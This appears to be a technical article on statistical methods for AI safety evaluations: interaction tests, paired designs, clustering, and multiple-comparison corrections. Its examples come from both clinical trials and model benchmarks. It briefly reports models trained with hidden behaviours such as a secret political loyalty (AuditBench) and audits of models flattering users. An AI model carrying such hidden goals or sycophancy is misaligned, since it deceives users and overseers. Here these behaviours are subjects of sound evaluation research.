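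White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, explain that interaction tests on different scales disagree because they test different null hypotheses. Their example is a trial of ultrasound for infants with suspected hip problems. Among infants whose doctors strongly suspected a problem, ultrasound reduced the share who received treatment from 97% to 68%. In the moderate-suspicion group, 32% received treatment without ultrasound. If ultrasound had the same effect in both groups, that share would fall to 23% with the effect measured as a ratio of rates, 4% as a difference in percentage points, and 3.5% as an odds ratio. The observed figure was 28%, so the interaction test gave p = 0.14 for the ratio of rates and p < 0.001 for the percentage-point difference and the odds ratio.

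The choice of scale matters most when groups start from very different rates, as in that trial. In the invented evaluation, both groups start at an observed 10%, so an equal effect on any of the scales would give the same 3.7% in L. The results still differ by scale because the 10% in L rests on only 10 failures, and the old model's true rate there could have been higher. If the odds ratio were the same everywhere, the best-fitting true rates in L would be about 13.5% for the old model and 5.5% for the new one. If the drop in percentage points were the same, they would be about 13% and 7%. The new model's 9 observed failures are closer to 7 than to 5.5, so the data are weaker evidence against an equal drop in points.

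White and Elbourne see the interaction test as a check on whether a trial's overall result applies to everyone in it. They recommend choosing, before the analysis, the scale on which the effect is least likely to vary between groups. That choice depends on why the groups differ. In one of their examples, 20% of one community and 80% of another are unvaccinated, and a campaign is expected to halve the first community's rate to 10%. If the second community's rate is higher only because it has never had a campaign, its rate should also halve, to 40%. If people there distrust vaccines, a fall to 64% is more plausible, which gives the same odds ratio as in the first community.

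An evaluator can reason the same way about L. If the old model failed more in L only because nobody had collected safety data in that language, new data might remove the same share of failures as elsewhere, and the ratio of failure rates is a sensible scale. If the remaining failures in L are harder to fix than those elsewhere, the odds ratio is better. Percentage points are a poor default for the test because a slice with a 2% failure rate cannot improve by 6 points. White and Elbourne accept presenting each group's results on a different scale from the test, so the evaluator can still report percentage points alongside it.

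When a change helps both groups by different amounts, measuring the outcome on a different scale can usually remove the interaction. An interaction in which the change helps one group and harms the other remains on any scale, so it is a more robust finding, provided that chance didn't produce it.

### The regression form, and one test for all slices

Most trials run the interaction test as a regression, as Schandelmaier and colleagues note. For the invented evaluation, the equation is

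log odds of failure = b₀ + b₁·New + b₂·L + b₃·(New × L)

where New is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one, and L is 1 for prompts in L and 0 for the others. The term b₁ is the change between models outside L, and b₂ is the gap between L and the rest in the old model, which is zero here. The interaction term b₃ is the extra change in L. It comes out at 0.935, the logarithm of 2.55, with the same standard error as before.

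The regression is more useful when the evaluator needs to account for another variable. For example, if L contains more prompts about a difficult topic, the evaluator can add topic and its interaction with New to the equation and see how much of b₃ remains.

The regression can also test whether the change differed among the twenty slices. The evaluator gives every slice except one its own term and an interaction with New, then checks whether the 19 interaction terms together improve the fit by more than expected by chance. This takes one test instead of twenty, and nobody has to choose a suspicious slice first. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) similarly recommends that, when several models answer the same questions, evaluators run one overall test before making a claim about any particular pair.

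However, an overall test easily misses a single odd slice. Suppose that, for the new model alone, the 19 slices other than L vary about as much as expected by chance. A chi-squared test for any variation among all 20 would typically give a statistic of about 24, below the 30.1 needed for significance. The p-value would be around 0.2, although testing L alone gives 0.016. The overall test works better when many slices differ moderately. An evaluator who had a good reason to suspect L in advance should test L directly and not treat a non-significant overall test as showing that L does not differ.

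### When both models answer the same prompts

The calculations so far treat the old and new models' results as if they came from different prompts. If both models answered the same ones, this throws away information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt and analysing those differences. The variance of the average difference is then

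[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] ÷ n

where A and B are the two models' scores on a prompt and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. With equal variances, pairing reduces the variance by a share equal to the correlation. Miller gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula implies one half.

The failure totals are not enough for this analysis. The evaluator needs to know which prompts each model failed on. Suppose the results were as follows:

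| | Both fail | Only the old model fails | Only the new model fails | Neither fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 7 | 3 | 2 | 88 |
| Elsewhere | 60 | 130 | 11 | 1,699 |

The totals are still 10 and 9 in L, and 190 and 71 elsewhere, but only five answers in L changed. This makes it much clearer that the upgrade did little there. The standard error of the 5.3-point contrast falls from 4.2 to 2.3, and the p-value falls from 0.21 to 0.02. If L had only 4 shared failures instead of 7, the p-value would be about 0.12. The 0.02 is imprecise because it relies on a normal approximation based on five changed answers. An evaluator who saved only the totals could not have calculated it.

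Pairing also works between slices if the prompts are translations of each other. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gives models the same 100 prompts in English and Somali and compares how often they refuse. It uses McNemar's test, which drops every prompt that gets the same result in both languages and tests whether the rest split evenly between those refused only in English and those refused only in Somali. With an old model, a new model and two languages, each prompt yields four results. For each prompt, the evaluator can subtract the old-to-new change in English from the change in the other language, then average these differences over all prompts. The standard error of that average comes from how much the differences vary between prompts.

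*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful than unpaired analysis. Mandujano Reyes found a smaller gain from pairing when he compared six language models on the same 1,497 questions. An overall test for differences between the models gave p = 0.013 without matching answers by question and p = 0.0005 with matching. His first attempt at a more elaborate regression lost this gain because it adjusted for the subject of each question but not for the question itself.

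### Prompts that come in families

Prompts within a slice are often not independent. If an evaluator writes ten templates and produces ten prompts from each by changing the details, a model that fails on one prompt is likely to fail on others from the same template. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of prompts per template and r is the correlation between results from the same template. With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 100 prompts give about as much information as 27 independent ones (100 ÷ 3.7). If this design effect applied throughout the invented evaluation, the standard errors would nearly double, and the p-value for the gap between L and the rest in the new model would rise from about 0.01 to 0.19. If the changes from old to new were equally correlated within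 templates, the paired p-value would rise from 0.02 to 0.24.

Even a weak correlation between results from the same template matters when each template has many prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. She cautions that this figure is an approximation and shouldn't be used as a real count in an exact formula for a confidence interval. Modeling the correlation directly is better, as is resampling whole templates to see how much the result changes. With only ten templates in a slice, any of these methods is rough, and adding templates helps much more than adding prompts to each one.

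Miller found that allowing for related questions made standard errors 1.1 times as large on one reading test, 3.05 times as large on another and 1.9 times as large on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

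Repeated answers to the same prompt raise the same problem, and they can also make it unclear what the evaluator is counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

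The correction for clustering can also go in the wrong direction. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected five answers from each of four models to each of 120 prompts, or 2,400 answers in total. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so for estimating an overall average, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only about 407 independent ones. But every model answered every prompt. A hard prompt affects all four models, and that effect mostly cancels out when they are compared, so the clustering makes the comparison more precise.

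*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how far Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, involves both situations. Its 8,830 responses come from only 350 prompts and carry about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, so the paper warns that its published intervals are less than half as wide as they should be. That warning applies to averages for a model or group of models. To compare three generations of Gemini on the same 350 prompts, the paper adds a paired test, which still finds very strong evidence of a difference.

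When comparing slices, the evaluator has to check whether each template appears on one side of the comparison or both. The comparison between L and other languages is less certain if templates are written only for L, and more certain if they are translated into every language. In the example with ten templates and a correlation of 0.3, using the same templates in two languages would cut the variance of the gap between them by a factor of about five, if each template is equally hard in both. This is an easy improvement for language slices but rarely possible for topic slices, because a template about fraud can't usually be reused for weapons.

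### Simulating results without an interaction

When an evaluation covers many models and many slices, some models will seem to have their own particular strengths and weaknesses by chance alone. A table of 40 models and 40 slices has 1,600 cells, and if each holds only a few prompts, the cells will differ widely even if the same slices are hard for every model. Simulating the noise can show how much of the variation it accounts for.

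Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, did this for two safety benchmarks. They first measured the interaction share, which is the proportion of a table's total variation that remains after accounting for each model's overall level and each column's overall difficulty. They then fitted a regression with no interaction terms, so a model's predicted log odds in any cell were the sum of a model effect and a column effect. They used those predictions to generate artificial results, with the same number of cases per cell as the real data, and calculated the interaction share again. Repeating this many times gave the range of shares that noise alone produces.

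| Benchmark | Size of table | Observed interaction share | Range without any interaction (90%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 19 × 16 | 0.185 | 0.058 to 0.072 |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 × 44 | 0.203 | 0.162 to 0.176 |

The observed shares are almost equal, but the SORRY-Bench share contains much more noise. On HarmBench, where the table crosses models with types of attack, noise makes up about a third of the share. On SORRY-Bench, it makes up 84% of the share, which Bhatti and Vaddina describe as widely quoted. The observed SORRY-Bench value is still above the simulated range, so the table contains some interaction, but only about a sixth as much as the raw figure suggests. The comparison also depends on the scale, since "no interaction" here means none in the log odds.

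An evaluator with two models and twenty slices can build a similar check without a regression. The evaluator keeps each prompt's two results together, randomly reassigns the prompts to twenty new slices of the same sizes, and records how much the change from the old model to the new one varies between slices. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often chance alone produces as much variation as the real slices have. If the prompts come from templates that are each used in only one slice, all prompts from a template should move together. The check assumes that the slices were equally hard for the old model. If they weren't, simulating from a regression is safer.

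### A scaffold that helped one model and hurt another

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras found an interaction too large for noise to explain. A scaffold is software around a model that organises its work, for instance by splitting a task into parts. Gringras preregistered a comparison between using a model directly and using it with each of three scaffolds. He ran six models on four safety benchmarks and collected 62,808 responses, of which he analysed 60,112. Many of the excluded responses came from the wrong version of Google's Gemini.

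The groups in this study are models instead of slices of prompts, but the test is the same. With six models and four configurations, there are (6 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 15 interaction terms. The overall test statistic was 493, and 25 would have been enough for significance. Gringras had built the software with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, so he repeated the test without that model and still got 315. His standard errors account for the repeated use of each test case, although he had to replace the regression he had registered with a simpler one.

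The clearest example comes from a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses. A scaffold called map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's earlier account on the forum LessWrong, reports that with this scaffold the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Meta's Llama 4. Averaged over the models, the change was 0.4 points and not significant.

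The two models stand out partly because they are the extremes among six. But each was tested on about 500 questions, and their changes differ by 35.6 points, roughly nine standard errors even without pairing, so picking the extremes cannot explain the gap. The choice of scale cannot explain it either, because the changes go in opposite directions. Both models ended up near 30%, which suggests that the scaffold overrode much of what had distinguished them. The scaffold also removed the multiple-choice options from most of the sub-questions, so some of the change may come from the measurement rather than from how sycophantic the models are.

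The average also hid smaller differences between models. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer lowered safety by 0.8 points overall, within the 2 points that Gringras had registered as negligible. But GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost 3.9 points with it, while Llama 4 gained 3.8. Whether the average effect was positive or negative also depended on the analysis. Gringras tried 384 combinations of analytic choices, such as which benchmarks to include and how to treat unreadable answers, and this scaffold significantly improved safety in 74% of them.

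## Allowing for the number of slices examined

Gringras reported how his result varied across all 384 analyses he tried. If he had published only one, readers could not have known whether it was the only one he ran or the most striking of many. L's p-value of 0.019 has the same problem, because L is the worst of twenty slices. Any correction depends on an honest count of everything the evaluator examined.

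### What to count

The number of comparisons can be much larger than the number of slices. If an evaluator checks 20 slices for both unsafe answers and needless refusals, using two graders, a strict and a lenient cut-off, and three versions of the model, they make 20 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 480 comparisons.

A workable rule is to count every comparison that the evaluator would have reported as a weak slice if it had come out badly. A second grader adds nothing to the count if the plan names the first grader as decisive and the evaluator reports the second one's results whatever they are. It does add to the count if the evaluator looks at both and leads with the more alarming one. The same goes for outcomes, cut-offs and model versions. Slices that the evaluator examined and then dropped always count. If 60 slices all had a true failure rate of 4%, the chance that at least one would look as bad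 as L is 68%, compared with 32% for twenty. (Algorithms that search for weak slices can examine thousands, which calls for other methods.)

Listing the slices in advance lets readers check how many were examined but doesn't reduce the number. *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (Roes and Wittes, 2023) records a panel discussion in which the statistician Janet Wittes repeats a colleague's warning that prespecifying a host of hypotheses amounts to prespecifying none. Another panellist, Tom Fleming, says "prespecified" often means only that a factor was on a list of about a dozen, which the investigators used to form about 25 subgroups. He would show such subgroups in a chart without p-values.

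Some comparisons need no correction. *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), guidance from Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, gives the example of a trial that defines its primary outcome in advance and treats all other outcomes as supportive. Similarly, an evaluator who named L as the only formal hypothesis before the run could test it at 0.05.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

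Suppose instead that the evaluator treated all twenty slices alike. The table lists some of them from worst to best, with the p-value for each against a true rate of 4%. The last three columns give the threshold the p-value has to meet under each correction.

| Rank | Failures in 100 | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (L) | 9 | 0.019 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
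| 2 | 7 | 0.106 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.106 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

With twenty comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If all twenty slices are sound, the chance that at least one has a p-value below this threshold is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, however the slices are related. This chance of at least one false alarm is called the family-wise error rate. L's p-value is well above the threshold. Multiplying L's p-value by twenty gives an adjusted p-value of 0.38, which the evaluator can compare with 0.05.

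Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni's and always flags at least as many slices. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, then 0.05/18, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here L fails the first comparison, so the evaluator flags nothing.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls a different quantity, the false discovery rate, or the expected share of false alarms among the slices flagged. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued that a false alarm does less damage when it is one of many findings than when it is one of few. The evaluator ranks the slices from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last one whose p-value is no greater than its rank times 0.0025, and flags that slice and every slice before it. If this flags k slices, the threshold is 0.0025k, and twenty sound slices would produce about 20 × 0.0025k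 = 0.05k false alarms, or 5% of the slices flagged.

No slice in the table meets its threshold, so L again goes unflagged. But under this method, whether L is flagged depends on the other slices' p-values. L's p-value of 0.019 would be low enough if seven other slices had p-values no higher than that, because the eighth threshold is 0.02. If another model's four worst slices had 12, 11, 10 and 9 failures, the p-values would be 0.0007, 0.0022, 0.0068 and 0.019. The evaluator would flag two slices with Bonferroni or Holm and three with Benjamini-Hochberg.

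These corrections make it much harder to detect a weak slice. To meet Bonferroni's threshold, a slice needs 11 failures in 100, and one with a true failure rate of 8% would reach that only 18% of the time. The TGA's guidance describes splitting the 0.05 among the tests without requiring equal shares, so the evaluator can give larger shares to the slices that matter most. For example, a plan could assign 0.03 to L and divide the remaining 0.02 among the other nineteen. L's 9 failures would then be significant, while the others would need 12 instead of 11. This is legitimate only if the evaluator chooses the split before seeing any results.

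### Thirteen tests of a clinical prompt

In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) applied both Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg to a study of language models answering medical questions. The study tested a prompt that makes a model list the evidence it has and lacks, judge whether this is enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it isn't. Four models each answered 300 question versions, many with clinical details left out, using both a standard prompt and this one, which gave 1,200 matched pairs. A grader model then graded whether each answer was overconfident, for example by giving a firm diagnosis without enough information. The overconfidence rate fell from 49.3% with the standard prompt to 24.7% with the new one.

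Afrasyab corrected for thirteen tests: one overall, four by model, three by source dataset and five by type of question. Twelve remained significant. The exception was diagnostic questions with complete information, where the rate fell only from 64.0% to 57.3%, with a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.16. This result would not have been significant without the correction either, because the uncorrected interval, from −1.8 to 15.2 points, included zero and Holm's method compares the largest p-value with the full 0.05.

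The choice of correction mattered for Grok 4.3, whose rate fell from 12.0% to 5.7% (p = 0.007). Bonferroni would have multiplied that p-value by thirteen, giving 0.09. The result remained significant under Holm because most of the other p-values were far smaller and had already passed.

Twelve significant results don't show that the prompt helped every subgroup equally, so Afrasyab ran an interaction test across the four models. The statistic was 52.2, well above the roughly 8 needed for significance. The reductions ranged from 43.0 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 6.3 for Grok, partly because the models had different baselines. GPT-5.5 improved by 19.3 points, about three times as much as Grok, but the prompt cut the odds of an overconfident answer by about 56% for both.

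Afrasyab also concludes that the prompt works mainly when information is missing, but reports no interaction test for this. The published intervals allow a rough check. The reduction was 27.8 points for questions with test results removed and 6.7 points for those with complete information. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 21-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors and would remain significant after correction for all ten pairs of question types, so the conclusion looks sound. The size of the overall effect is less certain, because a second grader put it at 13.1 points instead of 24.7, and correcting for thirteen tests does not resolve that difference.

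### Comparing several models

The number of comparisons grows quickly when an evaluation ranks models, because K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Four models form 6 pairs and six form 15, so comparing every pair of six models on each of twenty slices takes 300 tests.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Without correction, at least one of the six pairs of models differed significantly in 19% of simulations. A Bonferroni correction reduced this false-alarm rate to 4%, and a single overall test had a rate of 5%. Six independent tests would have had a rate of 26%. The uncorrected rate was lower, close to that of four independent tests, because the six tests overlap, with each model appearing in three pairs.

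In his real comparison of six models, the uncorrected tests gave 5 significant pairs out of 15, and only 3 remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction. When he analysed the same data with a regression instead of paired tests, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Both analyses are defensible, so a ranking that depends on this pair is not secure. He recommends correcting the pairwise tests even after a significant overall test, since the overall result doesn't show which models differ.

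### Slices that overlap

Slices also overlap when an evaluator divides the same prompts in several ways. A Swahili prompt about fraud that uses role-play belongs to a language slice, a topic slice and an attack slice. Wittes describes the same problem in forest plots, which show a trial's result in each subgroup. As a woman over 75, she belongs in both the row for women and the row for the elderly, and the two may suggest different treatments.

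Bonferroni remains valid for overlapping slices but can be much too strict. If two slices share 90% of their prompts, it counts them as two full comparisons, although the second adds very little chance of a false alarm. The evaluator can avoid this with a permutation test of the largest gap:

1. For each slice, calculate the gap between its failure rate and that of all other prompts, divided by the standard error. Record the largest value.
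2. Shuffle the safe and unsafe labels among all the prompts, leaving each prompt in its original slices.
3. Recalculate every slice's gap and record the largest.
4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.

The adjusted p-value for the worst slice is the share of shuffles in which the largest gap is at least as big as the largest gap in the real data. Every shuffle preserves the overlaps between slices, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the number of independent comparisons. Dividing each gap by its standard error keeps tiny slices from dominating. Results from the same template should again stay together in each shuffle.

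The twenty slices in the invented evaluation don't overlap, so the test improves only slightly on Bonferroni, giving L an adjusted p-value of about 0.3 instead of 0.38. The improvement would be larger with sixty heavily overlapping slices. But the test can't identify which of two overlapping slices is the source of a weakness. If most prompts in L also use role-play, L and the role-play slice may both look weak for the same reason, and separating their effects requires a regression that includes both.

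### Hazard categories and sub-hazards

A clinical trial may record several hundred kinds of side effect, which doctors group by body system, such as the heart or the skin. A drug that harms the heart will probably cause several kinds of heart problem, so an excess of one is more believable if related problems are also more common. Safety evaluations often group hazards in a similar way, dividing broad categories such as fraud into sub-hazards such as phishing and fake invoices.

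In *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data*, Mehrotra and Heyse (2004) proposed a two-level correction. They apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the smallest p-values, one from each body system, and also to the side effects within each system. They flag a side effect only if it passes at both levels. A large body system has more chances to produce a small p-value, so a later version first adjusts for the number of side effects in the system. It then pools the side effects from all the systems that pass and applies Benjamini-Hochberg once more, according to *c212.DFDR*, Carragher's documentation for a program that runs this version.

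Suppose an evaluation has five hazard categories with four sub-hazards each, and 100 prompts per sub-hazard. The fraud sub-hazards have 11, 9, 9 and 4 failures, and no other sub-hazard has more than 7. Ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg on all twenty flags only the sub-hazard with 11. Under the later two-level version:

- The smallest p-value in fraud is 0.0022, which becomes 0.009 after adjusting for four sub-hazards.
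- The threshold for the best of five categories is 0.05/5 = 0.01, so fraud passes. The other categories fail.
- The evaluator now corrects for only the four fraud sub-hazards. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and the p-values are 0.0022, 0.019, 0.019 and 0.57. The first three pass.

Nine failures are therefore enough to flag a sub-hazard in the fraud category, but they would not be enough in a category whose other sub-hazards looked normal.

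Berry and Berry's *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety* (2004) uses a Bayesian model for the same purpose. For each side effect, the model allows some probability that the drug has no effect. If there is an effect, the model assumes that its size resembles the drug's effects on other side effects in the same body system and, to a lesser extent, those in other systems. The model then gives the probability that the drug increases each side effect, and the investigator flags those above some threshold, such as 95%. There is no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because the model already lowers the probability for a high count when related side effects show no similar increase. De Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024) review 18 such methods in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* and note that the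 threshold can also vary with severity. An evaluator could set a lower threshold for bioweapons than for insults, accepting more false alarms about the more serious harm.

Carragher (2015) compared these approaches on 500 simulated trials in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*. Each trial had 450 patients in each arm and 45 kinds of side effect, nine of which the drug really made more common.

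| Method | Real effects found, of 4,500 | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 4,374 | 682 |
| Bonferroni | 3,258 | 12 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4,022 | 114 |
| Two-level (later version) | 4,317 | 72 |
| Berry and Berry | 4,303 | 9 |

The grouped methods found nearly as many real effects as uncorrected testing, with far fewer false alarms. With 1,100 patients per arm, even Bonferroni missed only 14 effects, but uncorrected testing still produced 707 false alarms, so a larger sample does not solve the problem of false alarms.

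The simulation favours grouping, because seven of the nine real effects made up one complete body system. Carragher reports smaller differences between methods when the side effects were independent. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues warn that the results of all these methods depend on how investigators assign events to groups. Evaluators face the same risk, since a phishing prompt could belong under fraud or cybercrime. They should set the categories before the run. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, an account of a European system for finding drugs that cause birth defects, recommends the two-level correction because it is simple and works better than a single Benjamini-Hochberg step.

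### Whether to correct at all

Mehrotra and Heyse argue for correction because too many false positives can needlessly complicate the safety profile of a safe drug. Other drug safety specialists think correction does more harm than good. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, calls adjustment "counterproductive" when the tests serve only to flag potential risks. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues explain that trials are usually too small to give firm answers about side effects, and that Bonferroni makes investigators even more likely to miss real ones. They recommend using the analysis to find signals for further study, without drawing definite conclusions about safety.

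Practice varies too. *Musculoskeletal Adverse Event Signals Associated With Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Tirzepatide*, a 2026 study of side-effect reports, screened 270 drug-side effect pairs without correction and described all its findings as hypotheses. *The real-world safety evaluation of the selective NaV1.8 inhibitor suzetrigine*, also from 2026, used Benjamini-Hochberg as its main correction and Bonferroni as a check.

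The case against correcting the first test is strong when a flag leads only to a small follow-up test, because the follow-up controls the false alarms. Suppose the evaluator runs 400 fresh prompts on every slice with 7 or more failures, and confirms a weakness only if at least 27 of them fail. If all twenty slices truly fail 4% of the time, about two will need a follow-up, which takes about 850 prompts in total, and the chance of confirming any weakness is below 2%. A slice that truly fails 8% of the time has a 59% chance of being confirmed. If the evaluator instead added the same 850 prompts to the original test and applied a Bonferroni correction, the chance of detecting that slice would be only about 25%.

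This argument depends on someone taking the second look. Johnson, Dolk and colleagues (2026), in *Case‐malformed signal detection and prioritisation using EUROmediCAT data for pharmacovigilance in pregnancy*, screened 1,611 pairs of medicines and birth defects with a Bayesian model and found 153 signals. They ranked these by the estimated extra days that babies would spend in hospital, examined the top 20 more closely and recommended 10 for independent study. When there are more flags than anyone can check, checking a false alarm may leave a real problem unchecked. An evaluator with limited time can likewise rank flags by likely harm, or choose a false discovery rate that suits the time available. Screens for birth defects have used rates as high as 50%. At that rate, Benjamini-Hochberg would flag only slice L in the invented evaluation, which seems about right for deciding where to write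 more prompts.

Following up a subgroup result can also be expensive, especially in medicine. Wittes describes a trial of the drug oregovomab for ovarian cancer, in which 79% of high-risk patients on the drug were disease-free at six months, compared with 39% on placebo (p = 0.04). The trial as a whole showed no effect, and lower-risk patients did worse on the drug. The investigators nonetheless ran a large trial in high-risk patients, and it found no difference.

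The case for correction is much stronger when the flag is the published conclusion. Readers of a safety report usually can't run 400 more prompts, and a developer may restrict the model in L because of the report. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, 8 failures are enough for a flag, so 62% of evaluations of a model with no weak slices would still flag at least one. But a corrected p-value above 0.05 doesn't justify reporting that no slice is weak. That conclusion requires a different calculation, with an upper limit on the failure rate in every slice, because Bonferroni would miss 82% of slices with twice the normal failure rate. For L, an evaluator could publish the 9 failures in 100, the p-value of 0.019 for L alone and the 0.38 after allowing for twenty slices, and describe L as a candidate for retesting.

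## Confirming slices found by searching

Many evaluators now use software to search the evaluated model's failures and propose slices where that model performs poorly, rather than listing slices in advance. When a language model proposes the slices, the number of groups compared is unknown, so the evaluator can't correct for multiple comparisons. The evaluator can still test a proposed slice on prompts that weren't used in the search.

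### How the searches work

Some methods use clustering, in which a program represents each test case as a list of numbers and groups cases whose numbers are similar. *FailureScope* (2026) clusters 1,253 hard tasks mainly by which of 18 models fail on them, which was more informative than the content of the tasks. None of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data formed such clean clusters. The failures therefore have some real structure, but this doesn't show that any particular cluster is real, and a rerun gave 23 clusters instead of 25.

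*ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions in search of failures, then clusters the failures it finds. It treats the number of clusters as a sign of how varied a model's failures are, and models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86). But a model that fails more often also has more failures to cluster, which could produce the same correlation.

Other methods ask a language model to describe the weak slices in words. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version that shows the language model all the failed questions and asks what they have in common.

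Auditing agents go further and choose their own tests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each one. The agent questions the model and then makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Someone auditing a real model can't check the guesses against a known answer, and even a successful run may contain nine wrong ones, so the agent's findings still need to be tested.

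### EvalTree step by step

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arrange a benchmark's questions in a tree of skills and look for branches where the model does badly:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, leaving out the question's specific content.
2. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups with similar skills, then divides each group again, until every branch ends in a single question.
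4. A language model names each group by summarising the groups inside it.
5. Starting from the top, a statistical test checks whether the model's accuracy in a group is significantly below a threshold that the evaluator chose. The method reports the group only if every large enough subgroup directly beneath it also fails the test. Otherwise it moves down the tree.

The last rule stops the method from reporting "algebra" when the model struggles only with abstract algebra. On a mathematics benchmark, the tree showed that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of problems that require trigonometry to work out geometric relationships.

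A tree built on 2,000 prompts can contain up to 1,999 groups of two or more prompts, although the method ignores the smallest. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests, leaving any adjustment to the choice of threshold. A stricter threshold can reduce false alarms, but the evaluator still won't know how many remain.

Their better protection is a random split of each benchmark. They built the tree on one part and then placed the questions from the other part in it. Accuracy on the new questions in weak groups was generally below the threshold. Training a model on extra questions aimed at the weak groups also raised its mathematics score 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics questions. Both results would be hard to explain if most of the weak groups were noise, but a few could still be noise because these checks assess the groups together.

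### Why a found slice looks worse than it is

A search for the worst slice tends to select slices whose measured failure rate is high by chance, so the worst of twenty equally sound slices typically shows about double its true failure rate. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with several treatments, calls this bias the winner's curse.

The bias also affects slices that really are weak. Suppose a slice has a true failure rate of 8% and the evaluator flags it only at 9 or more failures. When it is flagged, it will show 10.6 failures on average. With the Bonferroni threshold of 11 failures, that average rises to 12.2. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but further exaggerates the weaknesses that pass it.

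*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how this misleads medical researchers. In a small trial, a drug appears to cut the rate of some event by 35%, so the researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. But the true reduction is 8%, so the second trial is far too small to detect it, and everyone concludes that the first result failed to replicate. An evaluator who assumed that L's true rate was 9% would make the same mistake. About 160 new prompts would give 80% power to distinguish a true rate of 9% from 4%, but if L's true rate is 6%, that retest would detect the weakness only 29% of the time.

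Repantis and colleagues designed a test which shows that searching can exaggerate a gap, but only to a limited extent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables, and some questions required three lookups instead of one. The error rate was 67 percentage points higher on the longer questions in the half of the data they searched, and 48 points higher in the other half. Six patterns passed their checks. The three with the largest gaps in the searched half had smaller gaps in the other half, while the other three had larger ones. Some of this change is noise, since each half had only 80 questions, but the largest gaps also have the most room to shrink.

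### Retesting L

Suppose the evaluator writes 400 fresh prompts in L. If the true failure rate is 4%, the expected number of failures is 16, and the actual count would usually fall between 9 and 24. At a true rate of 9%, the expected number is 36 and the usual range is 25 to 47, so the retest separates the two rates well. The table shows three possible results.

| Failures in 400 | Estimated rate (95% interval) | Probability of at least this many if the true rate is 4% |
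| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4.0% (2.5% to 6.4%) | 0.54 |
| 24 | 6.0% (4.1% to 8.8%) | 0.034 |
| 36 | 9.0% (6.6% to 12.2%) | below 0.0001 |

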